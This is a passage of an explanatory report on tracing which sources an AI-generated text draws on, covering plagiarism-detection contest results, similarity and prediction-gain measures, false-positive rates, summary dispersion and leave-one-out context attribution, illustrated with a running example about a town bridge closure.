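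DCG = sum over places i from 1 to 10 of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

A paper that is not a source has grade 0 and earns no points. Sources of grades 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 3 and 7 points. The divisor reduces these points further down the list, so a source earns all its points in first place, 63% in second, 50% in third and 29% in tenth. Dividing the total by the total for a perfect list gives a score between 0 and 1.

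A text might have three sources, graded 2, 1 and 1. A perfect list would earn 3 + 0.63 + 0.5, or 4.13 points. A system that ranks the most important source first and misses the other two would earn 3 points, for an nDCG of 0.73. A system that always did this would average about 0.70 over the 200 texts, so a score of that size can come from finding only one source per text.

| System | nDCG, first 10 | Recall, first 10 | Recall, first 100 |
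|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP, the winner | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.963 |
| Team ENGsTF | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.840 |
| Team FosuAI | 0.626 | 0.630 | only 10 returned |
| BM25, whole documents | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.726 |
| Matching of numbers | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.220 |

The winner's lead is clearer in recall than in nDCG. The winner found 85% of all sources within its first ten guesses, while BM25 found 58%. Most other teams often retrieved only the last paper in a chain of three and missed the first two, whose text the model had rewritten twice. Team JLP's results show that the earlier papers had still left traces.

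Detecting paraphrase by matching numbers worked badly, although the organisers had noticed that models seldom change them. The organisers do not explain the result. Two possible reasons are that a paper merged from several others may keep few of their numbers, and that values such as 10 or 0.5 occur in thousands of papers. The method might work better on a press note, since very few documents would contain both "£2.4 million" and "3 March".

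For one of the 200 texts, no system found a connection to the sources. A DeepSeek-R1 model had received papers on making videos from stories and on image recognition, but it wrote about digital health tools and mental well-being. The organisers read the text and could find no connection either. The detectors were probably right, since a model can receive a document and still write something that does not depend on it.

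### Texts that nobody filtered

The organisers also made a second set, which they consider more realistic. GPT-OSS received three complete papers in one prompt and wrote a new one. The organisers removed only faulty outputs, which left 543 texts. The published results for this set contained an error because some of the texts were invalid, and the organisers have since corrected them. In the corrected results, BM25 scored 0.477, Linq 0.450 and number matching 0.065, while the best entry tested reached 0.729. Nobody has tested the winning system on this set because its team, JLP, had not submitted its code.

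The best score here is higher than every team's score on the filtered texts except JLP's, but nDCG is not comparable between the two sets. All three sources have the same grade in the second set, so finding one and ranking it first scores 0.47 instead of 0.73. The organisers prefer *mean reciprocal rank* for this set, because some of the sources may have left no trace in the text. This measure is 1 divided by the position of the first true source, averaged over all texts. A true source in first place scores 1, and one in fourth place scores 0.25.

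The unfiltered texts were harder by this measure. BM25's score dropped from 0.832 to 0.570 and Team FosuAI's from 0.935 to 0.774. Scores also varied more from text to text, and there were more texts on which every system did badly. The organisers left this set out of the main ranking because they could not say whether all the texts still contained enough source material to count as plagiarism.

In the filtered set, systems recovered more sources from texts by GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 than from texts by the two models with 8 billion parameters, which seem to lose more of the early papers along the chain. A more capable model's sources are therefore not necessarily harder to trace, at least when nobody tells the model to hide them.

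### Why words seemed to beat meaning in 2026

In 2025, Linq's embeddings scored 0.61, against 0.08 for exact matching. A year later, BM25, which counts words, scored 0.553, against 0.391 for the same embeddings. Three differences between the tests explain most of this apparent reversal.

Exact matching and BM25 both compare words, but the 2012 exact-matching baseline needs a run of 50 identical characters, which one synonym can break. BM25 only needs the same rare words to occur in both documents, in any order.

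Scientific papers are also full of rare words that a model cannot easily replace. A model can turn "we then measured" into "measurements followed", but it can rarely change the name of a particle, an algorithm or a material. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25 does well mainly because of these words and the length of the texts, which gives each one many such terms. BM25 would probably do less well on ordinary prose, because a reworded page of advice about sleep, for example, contains few rare words.

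Finally, the 2026 baseline compared whole documents using one similarity score, while the 2025 baseline compared paragraphs, each of which came from a single source. A paper merged from three others has an embedding somewhere between theirs, and an unrelated paper that touches on all three subjects may be closer to it than any of the real sources. Searching with one sentence at a time avoids this problem, because each sentence usually depends on fewer sources than the whole paper.

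Guo and colleagues used the 200 filtered texts to measure how much the size of the search unit matters. The table gives nDCG for the first ten results. The whole-document figure for Linq comes from the organisers, who used a slightly different set-up.

| Method | Searching with the whole document | Searching sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.448 | 0.624 |
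| Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.743 |

When the search runs on single sentences, the embeddings overtake BM25 by a wide margin. Searching by sentence raises BM25's recall in the first 100 results from 0.74 to 0.86, but its nDCG hardly changes because BM25 adds up evidence word by word in either case. The 2026 baselines therefore show that one embedding is a poor summary of a long text with several sources, not that counting words is better than comparing meanings.

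### Combining searches and reordering the results

The best systems combine word matching with embeddings. Team JLP searched with each sentence twice, once with BM25 and once with embeddings, and merged the results. The team also wrote 200 practice texts from the collection, which let it test settings that other teams had left at their defaults.

A common way to merge lists is *reciprocal rank fusion*, which uses only each paper's position in the lists, not its original scores. In the version by Guo and colleagues, a paper scores 1 / (60 + its position) in each list, and these scores are added. A paper that comes first in one list and tenth in another scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. A paper that comes third in both scores slightly more, 0.0317, so the method favours papers that both searches rank highly.

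Guo and colleagues merged a BM25 search by sentence, a Linq search by sentence and a Linq search by abstract. Plain reciprocal rank fusion scored 0.686, worse than the Linq sentence search alone. Their own rule, which relies most on the sentence embeddings and uses the other two lists mainly as corrections, scored 0.768.

They then reordered the first 1,000 candidates with SCDG, which measures how much easier each candidate makes the text to predict, averaged over the 2% of tokens with the largest gains. The final score gave a weight of three quarters to SCDG and one quarter to the original ranking. This reordering alone raised nDCG from 0.768 to 0.832, and from 0.686 to 0.814 when they started from plain fusion.

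The score of 0.832 is higher than the winner's 0.799, but the comparison gives SCDG an advantage. Guo and colleagues chose their settings on 160 of the 200 contest texts and then reported results for all 200, whereas Team JLP tuned its system on its own texts.

Reordering does not always help. Team ENGsTF applied a ready-made model that reads a text and a candidate together. Replacing the old scores with the model's scores lowered nDCG from 0.613 to 0.491, while blending the two raised it to 0.642. The model could not process a whole paper, so the team split each text into chunks and used the highest chunk score.

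### Looking for the source with a search engine

In both PAN contests the source is certain to be in the collection. Someone checking a chatbot's answer can't be sure of having the source and will probably begin with a search engine. *SearchLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2026) describes a detector built around that search. It relies on the tendency of a language model to give nearly the same result when asked twice to reword the same text.

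Their example starts from the sentence "Forensic scientists were unable to say why she died." GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase was "The cause of her death could not be determined by forensic scientists." When the researchers asked again, the only difference was that "scientists" became "experts". If a search can find the original, a fresh paraphrase of it should therefore be closer to a suspicious text than the original is. The procedure has four steps:

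1. Search for a page that could be the source, and match its sentences with those of the text by the similarity of their embeddings. Keep the pairs that score above 0.86.
2. If more than half the sentences remain and their average similarity is above 0.99, classify the text as human writing.
3. Otherwise, have a language model paraphrase the matched part of the page, and compare the result with the text. If the similarity rises by at least 0.01, classify the text as a machine paraphrase.
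4. If the search finds no source, or the similarity does not rise enough, pass the text to an ordinary detector of AI writing.

The researchers tested it on Wikipedia passages that five models had paraphrased. They report the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing would give 0.5. Binoculars, a strong detector of AI writing, scores above 0.99 on text that models write from scratch. On the paraphrases, it scored 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.43, worse than guessing, for DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and Phi-4. Adding the search step before Binoculars raised the scores to 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.79 and 0.85 for the other three.

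SearchLLM tests whether a machine reworded a text, not whether the text derives from a particular page. Its second step would classify a Wikipedia article copied word for word by a chatbot as human-written. But the method also finds a candidate source page, which is what an editor needs, and the test in its third step could provide useful evidence. If a new paraphrase of the council's note by the same model were very close to the Eastmere paraphrase, the note would be a stronger candidate.

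Real use would be harder than this test. The researchers knew the passages came from Wikipedia and searched for them with Wikipedia's own search engine, and even then paraphrased text was harder to find than human text. They also made the fresh paraphrase with the same model that had written the suspicious text. An editor seldom knows which model wrote a text, and another model may reword the same page quite differently.

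## Does a high similarity score show that the source was used?

A high similarity score shows that the source was used only if the match is long and nearly word for word. Two writers do not produce the same two hundred words by accident, so a match of that length shows that one used the other's text, unless both copied a third. A close paraphrase has no such match, so detectors rely on moderate scores, which also occur between texts written independently. *DCS* (2026), a proposal for detecting copyright infringement by generative models, states that "output similarity alone is not a causal notion".

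Two reporters who each telephone the engineers about the Mill Street bridge will write similar articles. Both will use words such as "bridge" and "rust" because they share a topic, and some of their phrasing ("will close to traffic") is standard. They may also have started from the same council note, and shared origins like this make news hard to trace. Shared facts are the hardest cause of similarity to allow for, because any correct account must contain the names and numbers that best identify a source, and reporters at the same meeting will quote the same councillor. Language models can also produce the same sentence separately because they favour probable wording, which *DCS* calls "independent statistical convergence".

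Even when copying did occur, a match can be misleading about who copied whom. Citron and Ginsparg describe an arXiv author who seemed to have copied a passage from a second author, but the second had taken it from an earlier paper by the first. In another case, two people had written an article together, and each felt entitled to reuse a block of it.

### Two stories about one event

*Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) contains groups of news articles from newser.com, where editors summarise an event and link to the stories they cite. Guo and colleagues used these groups to test whether covering the same event is enough to raise SCDG, their measure of how much easier a text is to predict given a candidate source. They drew one pair of articles from each of 8,000 groups, treated every pair as not plagiarised and held out 1,600 pairs for testing. They added the other 6,400 to 5,432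 scientific pairs from the 2025 plagiarism contest and used the combined set to choose each method's threshold.

The table gives results for the held-out news pairs and the scientific test pairs. The scientific counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Real scientific cases found (of 955) | Innocent scientific pairs flagged (of 404) | News pairs flagged (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
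| BM25 | 896 | 280 | 1,138 (71%) |
| Shared four-word runs | 893 | 137 | 505 (32%) |
| SCDG, mean gain | 814 | 52 | 1,006 (63%) |
| SCDG, share of tokens with a positive gain | 769 | 116 | 139 (9%) |
| SCDG, classifier on the distribution of gains | 791 | 167 | 2 (0.125%) |

The mean gain had the fewest false positives on scientific papers but almost the most on news stories. Among pairs in which the source was not used, the same threshold flagged 13% of those from scientific papers and 63% of those from news, so an error rate measured on scientific papers is a poor guide to the error rate on news.

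For each pair, the classifier in the last row uses the mean gain, the median gain and the share of tokens with a positive gain. This could plausibly work because one report of an event should help a model predict the names and figures in another report but do little for the words in between, which produces a high mean and a low median. In a reworded passage, the gains should spread over many more words.

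But the 0.125% does not measure how well the classifier recognises reuse in news, because the test includes no news pairs known to involve reuse. A program that answered "no" to every news pair would get a better score, 0%.

The training data also pushed the classifier towards that answer. All 3,822 examples of reuse were scientific papers, while 6,400 of the 8,010 examples without reuse were news stories, so the classifier could reduce its errors just by learning what gains look like in news. It flagged 41% of the scientific pairs without reuse and almost none of the news pairs, which fits this explanation.

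### What the news pairs contain

Guo and colleagues call their figure a proxy because they had no record of which articles drew on which others. Some of their pairs must share a source. Metales and colleagues chose 250 pairs of articles from different outlets that seemed to cover the same event, leaving out near copies. Two of them labelled every pair without seeing any detector's score and agreed on 225. Of these, 100 were independent reports, 63 came from the same source, 40 were about different events and 22 were unclear.

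If the newser.com pairs had the same mix, about 450 of the 1,600 would share a source. The real number may be lower, since an editor has little reason to link to two versions of one agency story, but it is very unlikely to be as low as two. Not flagging such pairs could be defended on a strict reading, because neither article used the other. But the texts look much the same as when one newspaper rewrites another's article, so a classifier that doesn't flag two versions of an agency story would probably not flag such a rewrite either.

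Other pairs include an irrelevant article, so a detector gets credit for not flagging them even though they are too easy to test it. In *Multi-News+*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024) had five instances of GPT-3.5 vote on whether each article in the collection was relevant to its group's summary. The vote classed 27,052 of the 153,091 articles (18%) as irrelevant. Some were notices from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, that the collection had picked up in place of the news story. Guo and colleagues excluded texts under 200 characters, which would remove the shortest notices but leave longer irrelevant pages.

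### What the calibration costs

On the scientific pairs, the calibrated classifier found 83% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 41% of the other pairs. The mean gain, with its threshold set on scientific pairs alone, found 97% and wrongly flagged 20%. The classifier missed 164 real cases, while the mean gain would miss about 29 in a test set of the same size. The classifier's F1 was 0.827, barely above the F1 from flagging every pair.

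The version of SCDG that passed the news test was nearly useless on scientific papers, and the version that did well on scientific papers flagged most of the news pairs. The share of tokens with a positive gain is the best compromise in the table. It found 81% of real cases but also flagged 29% of the scientific pairs that were not real cases.

The pairs that Metales and colleagues labelled allow a fairer test, although they did not run SCDG on them. The table gives the chance that a related pair scores higher than an independent one, so guessing would give 0.5. The related pairs are articles and their rewrites by phi4 in the middle column, and the 63 pairs that journalists wrote from a common source in the last column.

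| Score | Rewrites by a language model | Journalists' versions of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of five-word runs | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, and models that read both texts together | 0.66 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Shared names, dates and figures | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

Several simple scores can therefore distinguish independent coverage of an event from a machine rewrite that keeps the source's names and numbers. They do much worse on journalists' versions. Overlap of five-word runs does best on those because some of the journalists kept long passages.

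Even if a similarity score ranks pairs well, it may be hard to choose a threshold that separates rewrites from independent reports. Metales and colleagues used several models to compare the rewrites with a smaller set of 11 confirmed independent reports. Depending on the model, the median cosine similarity to the original article was 0.84 to 0.94 for the independent reports and 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites. An editor can't tell whether a score of 0.92 is suspicious without knowing how the model scores independent reports.

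### When real cases are rare

Precision falls as real cases become rarer, and about 70% of the pairs in the SCDG test were real cases because Greiner-Petter and colleagues had built the 2025 contest data to consist mostly of reuse. If π is the share of real cases, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))

SCDG's best results on the scientific pairs give r = 0.97 and f = 0.20, and the table shows the precision that follows.

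| Share of real cases | Precision |
|---|---|
| 70% | 92% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 2% |

If the source was used in 2% of cases, about ten accusations in eleven are wrong. This assumes that the false positive rate stays at 0.20, which the news test gives good reason to doubt.

A flag multiplies the odds that the source was used by r / f, which is about 4.9 here. Odds of 1 to 49 become roughly 1 to 10. The resulting probability is much higher when other evidence already points to the source. If a search log shows that a model fetched the Eastmere note, and an investigator puts the probability that the answer derives from it at 50%, a flag raises that probability to 83%.

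Searching a large collection makes a false match more likely, because each candidate is another chance for error. Even if a detector's false positive rate were only 0.1% for each candidate, comparing an output with a shortlist of 1,000 pages would produce one false match on average.

If 2% of outputs are real cases, a detector with a recall of 0.97 needs a false positive rate of about 0.2% for nine in ten of its accusations to be right. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests of whether a text was in a model's training data should be judged by how many real cases they find at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard.

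A false positive rate this low takes many innocent texts to demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n innocent texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 innocent texts with no errors, and the SCDG test had only 404 innocent pairs in each test portion.

### Setting the threshold on innocent texts

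Guo and colleagues chose the SCDG thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the training pairs, so the thresholds depend on the mix of pairs. When they added the news pairs, the mean gain's recall on scientific papers fell from 97% to 85%, although the papers and the scores had not changed.

An investigator can also set the threshold from innocent texts alone, by scoring 999 texts that cannot derive from the source and counting how many score at least as high as the suspicious output. If four do, the chance that an innocent text would score so high is about (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. About five in 1,000 innocent outputs would reach that score, so if 50 outputs in a batch of 1,000 reach it, roughly a tenth of the accusations will be wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) uses similar reasoning to test whether texts were in a model's training data, and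 adjusts for the number of texts tested.

For the calculation to be reliable, the innocent texts should differ from the suspicious output only in that they were written without the source. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, criticise the common practice of estimating false positives from texts published after a model's training ended, which cannot be in its training data. Newer texts mention newer people and events, so a test can look accurate merely by telling old texts from new ones.

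### What would the output have looked like without the source?

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that an output depends on a work if the model would not have produced that output without the work in its training data. Testing this directly on a large commercial model would require retraining it without the work, which would be far too expensive. Investigators therefore have to use one of three kinds of substitute.

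For the Eastmere note, the best comparison is with articles on the same topic by reporters who did their own work. If there are none, as may happen in a small town, an investigator could collect other councils' notes about bridge closures and independent articles about each. Someone has to check that the articles are independent. Metales and colleagues had a program select coverage of the same event by different outlets, but when they checked 40 pairs by hand, only 11 were independent and 21 were about different events.

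Pairing outputs with the wrong source is easier but less informative. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), two people rated 144 responses beside their true sources and 48 beside mismatched ones, without knowing which were which. They found no close copying in any mismatched pair. This supports the raters' judgments, but a detector could pass the same test just by checking whether the two texts share a subject. Text length matters too. A character-similarity score had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, but only 0.38 after adjusting for response length.

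Texts written before the source existed cannot derive from it, so any match is a false positive. In their Slovenian study, Kuntur and colleagues discarded matches with foreign reports that arrived after the article, and these can serve as such a control. They involved 419 articles, compared with 387 that matched a report received in time. If coincidental matches are as likely with earlier reports as with later ones, coincidence could account for most of the apparent reuse. The comparison is rough because the number of foreign reports that arrived before and after each article may differ.

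Older texts are a weak control for the Eastmere note because none of them can mention the closure. They would show how often standard phrasing produces a match, but not how often shared facts do.

**The same model without the source.** If a search tool supplied the note, the tool's operator can ask the model the same question many times with the note among the fetched pages and many times without it. If the answers written without the note resemble it just as closely, the resemblance is no evidence that the model used it. The question must stay the same because it can contain content from the source. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) gives the example of researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with passages from the book.

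*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) shows how much a control that hides the source can change the interpretation of test results. The experiment tested whether one part of an AI system had drawn on another part's private reasoning. An n-gram test indicated influence in 64% of cases when the reasoning was visible and in 54% when a mask hid it. A test that compared the probability of the same text under real and altered contexts indicated influence in 54% and 14% of cases, respectively. Without the masked condition, the n-gram test would have looked more sensitive.

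Removing the note does not remove other texts based on it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a published text influences other texts that a model may read. If the *Eastmere Gazette* reworded the note and the search tool still fetches the *Gazette*, the answer may change very little, although the account is still the council's. To find out whose account it is, the operator has to remove the rewrites as well.

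A publisher can also prepare a control in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random detail to a text before releasing it, such as a nine-digit number on each news article. A nine-digit number would rarely survive rewording, but the council could randomly pick one of the sixty minutes after 6 a.m. as the time when workers will close the bridge. A model with no access to the note, or to anything that repeats it, would have only a one in sixty chance of giving the right minute. An answer that omits the minute would not settle whether the model used the note, since models often drop details. In the private-reasoning experiment, the researchers planted random strings and absurd claims, and the system repeated none of them, even when the text was in plain view.

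## How can one dominant source be told from a synthesis of many?

A model can use the council's note by taking one figure from it or by rewording all of it, so evidence that the model used the note doesn't show how much of the answer depends on it. Measuring that dependence requires looking at all the sources together.

### How many documents an output needs

Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, measure the *dispersion* of a text, meaning how many source documents it takes to cover its content. Their procedure has five steps:

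1. Split the output and every source into claims, short statements built around one verb.
2. Align the claims. A trained model scores each pairing of an output claim with a source claim, and a source covers every output claim that it matches. Drop the output claims that match no source.
3. Pick the source that covers the most claims. Then add whichever source covers the most of the remaining claims, and continue until no sources are left.
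4. After each addition, record the coverage, which is the share of the matched claims that the chosen sources cover together. Plotted against the number of sources, these shares form a curve that rises to 1.
5. Take the area above the curve.

If covₖ is the coverage with k sources and n is the number of sources, the area is

dispersion = (1 / n) × Σ (1 − covₖ)

Suppose two outputs each make ten claims and the model had three sources. In the first output, one source covers nine claims and another adds the tenth. In the second output, the best source covers four claims, and the other two add three each.

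| Output | One source | Two sources | Three sources | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one source | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.03 |
| Three sources combined | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.30 |

Wolhandler and colleagues divide by ten instead of n and multiply by 100, so on their scale these outputs score 1 and 9. They use a fixed divisor because a summary that needs five of 20 documents should score higher than one that needs two of three.

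Adding sources one at a time can miss the best combination. On two datasets the researchers also tried every combination, and the scores changed by at most 0.1.

The Eastmere paraphrase makes about seven claims, all of them in the council's note, so its dispersion is 0. The synthesis makes nine. If all three notes mention the closure, the council's note covers four claims (the closure, its date, its length and the cost of the repair), and the bus company and the traders' association add two each. The ninth claim, that the repair is only part of the cost, matches no note and is excluded. Coverage is 0.50 with one note, 0.75 with two and 1.0 with all three, which gives a dispersion of 0.25, or 7.5 on the published scale. Unlike n-gram containment, this measure ranks the two texts correctly.

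### What it found in news summaries

Wolhandler and colleagues began with nine topics from Multi-News, the newser.com collection. Each topic had four source articles, and people had matched every claim in the editor's summary to them by hand. One article was enough to cover 70% of a summary's claims, and two covered 95%.

They then ran the automatic measure on human-written summaries from several collections. WCEP-10 has single-sentence summaries from Wikipedia's current events page. DUC and TAC were summarisation contests run by NIST, the US standards institute.

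| Collection | Sources per topic | Summary length (tokens) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

A score of 1.8 means the uncovered shares add up to 0.18, so the best single article in Multi-News covers at least 82% of the summary on average. Human editors wrote these summaries, so a low score is normal for ordinary news writing and does not prove close paraphrase.

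Dispersion scores depend heavily on the length of the text. DUC 2001–02 and DUC 2003–04 both have ten sources per topic, but the longer summaries score 10.2 and the shorter ones 6.6. A short summary has room only for the main facts, which most of the sources contain. The score also depends on the number of sources. Twenty-five sources with equal and separate contributions would score 120, and three would score 10. An investigator should therefore compare an answer's dispersion only with that of texts of similar length written from a similar number of sources.

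Five automatic summarisers, all older than today's chatbots, scored lower than people on both DUC 2004 (2.5 to 4.7, against 7.2 for people) and TAC 2011 (1.9 to 3.9, against 4.6).

The researchers also retrained a summariser called PRIMERA to write from only the document that best covered the human summary. It scored about as well as with all the documents on Multi-News and WCEP-10, better on TAC, and worse on DUC. These scores overstate how well a single document would do in real use, because choosing it required the human summary, which a real system would not have.

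### The claim that no source contains

The measure failed on summaries of medical research. One cause, which is easy to fix, was abbreviations. The alignment model did not connect "QT autograft" with "quadriceps tendon graft" until the researchers spelled out the abbreviation.

The other, harder cause is that the alignment step matches each output claim to one source claim that supports it. When trials disagree, a good summary reports that the evidence is mixed. No single trial contains that claim, so the alignment step discards the summary's main conclusion. Dispersion therefore measures how widely a writer gathered facts, but not what the writer concluded from them. The same happened above to the claim that the £2.4 million repair is only part of the cost, which is the sentence that makes the Eastmere text a synthesis.

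Invented claims also drop out of the comparison because they match no source, and they can be common. *From Single to Multi* (2024) asked five language models to summarise what several documents had in common on a given subtopic, and found that up to 45% of the content was hallucinated for news and up to 75% for conversations. An investigator should read the unmatched claims, because they may include original insights as well as inventions.

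### Do models weigh all their sources?

An output can also show synthesis by reflecting what its sources say on balance. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested this with film reviews in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* Staff at the review site Rotten Tomatoes condense critics' reviews into a short consensus, which the site publishes along with the share of reviews that were positive. The researchers had models write the consensus, used another model to score how favourable it sounded, and compared that score with the share of positive reviews.

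GPT-4's summaries accounted for 81% of the variation in the share of positive reviews, compared with 70% for the staff's own summaries and 16% to 61% for the other models'. The researchers then took films with mixed reviews and deleted more and more of the positive reviews, in steps of a tenth, and did the same with the negative ones. A summary based on the reviews should change as the mix changes. GPT-4's figure fell to 46%, and most models' verdicts changed only after a large change in the reviews.

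DeYoung and colleagues speculate that models may have memorized the original consensus during training, in which case GPT-4's first result came partly from knowing the films. A model that reworded one review and ignored the rest would also look insensitive in this test, so the test shows that synthesis is lacking but not what the model did instead.

Shuffling the reviews, which should make no difference, also changed the verdict, though less for GPT-4 than for most models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash favors the first source. The model received 40 sets of three articles on abortion (one supportive, one neutral, one opposed) in all six orders and wrote a neutral overview each time. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, the overview was closer to whichever article came first,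 by 0.02 to 0.04. ROUGE-L and a test of factual consistency showed no significant effect. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) likewise found that order changed word overlap by less than 0.02 in summaries of political news. An effect that small would not turn a summary of three sources into a paraphrase of one. Merging papers in stages had a far larger effect in the PAN 2026 contest, where the earliest sources in a chain were the hardest to recover.

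More recent tests with harder material still find weaknesses. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, and the best scored 3.17 out of 5 even when it received the right studies. When the researchers supplied false evidence, every model worked it into a coherent false conclusion. *SciExplore* (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a report, and found that they could collect correct pieces from several papers and still fail to combine them into a complete and consistent whole.

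### A claim in every source points to none

Coverage shows that a source would have been enough to write the output, but not that the model used it. If all three Eastmere notes mention the closure, its appearance in the answer doesn't help identify which note the model used. And if the *Eastmere Gazette* reworded the council's note, both texts would cover the entire close paraphrase, so they would tie for first in the greedy step and the program would choose between them arbitrarily.

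Only features found in one source and missing from the others can show whether an output relies mainly on that source or combines several. Database researchers reached the same conclusion about websites that copy one another's listings. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that shared false values suggest dependence much more strongly than shared true ones, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) adds that the less likely a shared value is to be true, the stronger the evidence of copying.

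A simplified version of the calculation shows how large the difference is. Let s be the chance that a copier takes a given value from the source, and p the chance that an independent writer would give the same value anyway. A match is then

(s + (1 − s) × p) / p

times as likely with copying as without it, and a mismatch is 1 − s times as likely. Take s = 0.8. For a correct closing date that 95% of independent writers would give, the ratio is 1.04, which is almost worthless. For a misprint that one independent writer in a hundred would make, it is about 80. A mismatch gives 0.2, so it counts against copying without ruling it out.

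The same 2009 paper describes a test for partial copying. If a source is much more or much less accurate on the items it shares with another source than on its other items, it probably took the shared items from that source. Similarly, if all the mistakes in an answer fall in the part that matches one web page, the model may have taken that part from the page.

### Putting the exclusive evidence together

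A fuller test than dispersion goes through the output and asks five things about each candidate source:

- which claims appear in this source and no other
- which details (figures, dates, names, degrees of precision) only this source has
- which errors only this source has
- whether the output shares unusual wording with it where the other sources put the point differently
- whether the output makes its points in this source's order

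For the three Eastmere notes, comparing claims is enough to tell the paraphrase from the synthesis. Six of the paraphrase's seven claims appear only in the council's note, and the other appears in all three notes. In the synthesis, three claims appear only in the council's note, two only in the bus company's and two only in the traders'. Of the claims found in just one note, the council's note therefore accounts for 6 of 6 in the paraphrase and 3 of 7 in the synthesis.

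When candidate sources overlap, the other checks help show which one the model reworded. For example, the *Gazette* story might keep everything in the council's note but open with the cost, misprint four damaged supports as five, and add that the bridge dates from 1931.

| In the close paraphrase | Council's note | *Gazette* story | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, date, length, bus diversion, cost | all present | all present | neither |
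| Corrosion in two thirds of the piers | four of six | five of six | the note |
| Order: closure, rust, buses, cost | same order | cost first | the note, weakly |
| "Corrosion", "piers", "crossing" | absent | absent | neither |
| No mention of 1931 | absent | present | the note, very weakly |

The fraction is the best evidence, because a model that had only the *Gazette* would have no basis for writing "two thirds". The order of the points can also be compared. Four points form six pairs, and the paraphrase matches the note's order on all six and the *Gazette*'s on three. Four points in random order would match the note's order one time in 24, but news writers do not order points at random, since they tend to put the closure first.

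"Exclusive" here means exclusive among the candidates compared. If a radio station's website also has the correct fraction and the council's order, the evidence supports the website as much as the note. The test also can't detect a source that a model used only for facts that the other sources share. The test's parts are well established, but no one has measured the error rate of the combination.

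### Taking a source out of the prompt

Rerunning a model without a source can show whether the model used that source and how much the source contributed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, as coverage does, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write the statement.

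The simplest removal test, *leave-one-out*, keeps the output fixed and has the model score it again. If R is the output, Q the question and C the set of sources, the effect of source i is

dropᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

This resembles the description-length gain of Guo and colleagues, except that their method compares one source with no source, while leave-one-out compares all the sources with all but one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns the drops into shares by setting negative ones to zero and dividing each by the total. With invented figures in nats, the Eastmere texts might give:

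| Source removed | Paraphrase: drop | Paraphrase: share | Synthesis: drop | Synthesis: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 45 | 0.98 | 24 | 0.40 |
| Bus company | 1 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Traders | −2 | 0 | 18 | 0.30 |

The same paper then counts a source as used only if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of sources. This rule works for the paraphrase but not for the synthesis, where a cut-off of one third would attribute the bus company's and traders' contributions to the model's own knowledge. The shares themselves are more useful than the used-or-not labels for telling one dominant source from several.

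In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared leave-one-out with BM25 and embeddings on sets of documents in which two contained different correct answers to a question and the rest were padding. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a needed document above a padding one. When the padding was about unrelated subjects, BM25 and embeddings were nearly perfect with 24 documents, while leave-one-out scored 0.83. When the padding was about the same subject but contained no answer, BM25 fell to 0.44 and embeddings to 0.48 with three documents, no better than guessing, while leave-one-out scored 0.88. The second test is more realistic, because the sources a search tool fetches for one question are nearly always about the same subject.

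They also found that each document appears to matter less when the prompt contains more of them. They estimate that doubling the number of documents cuts the share that count as used by nearly 40%. A threshold that works for three sources will therefore miss many sources that were actually used when there are 24.

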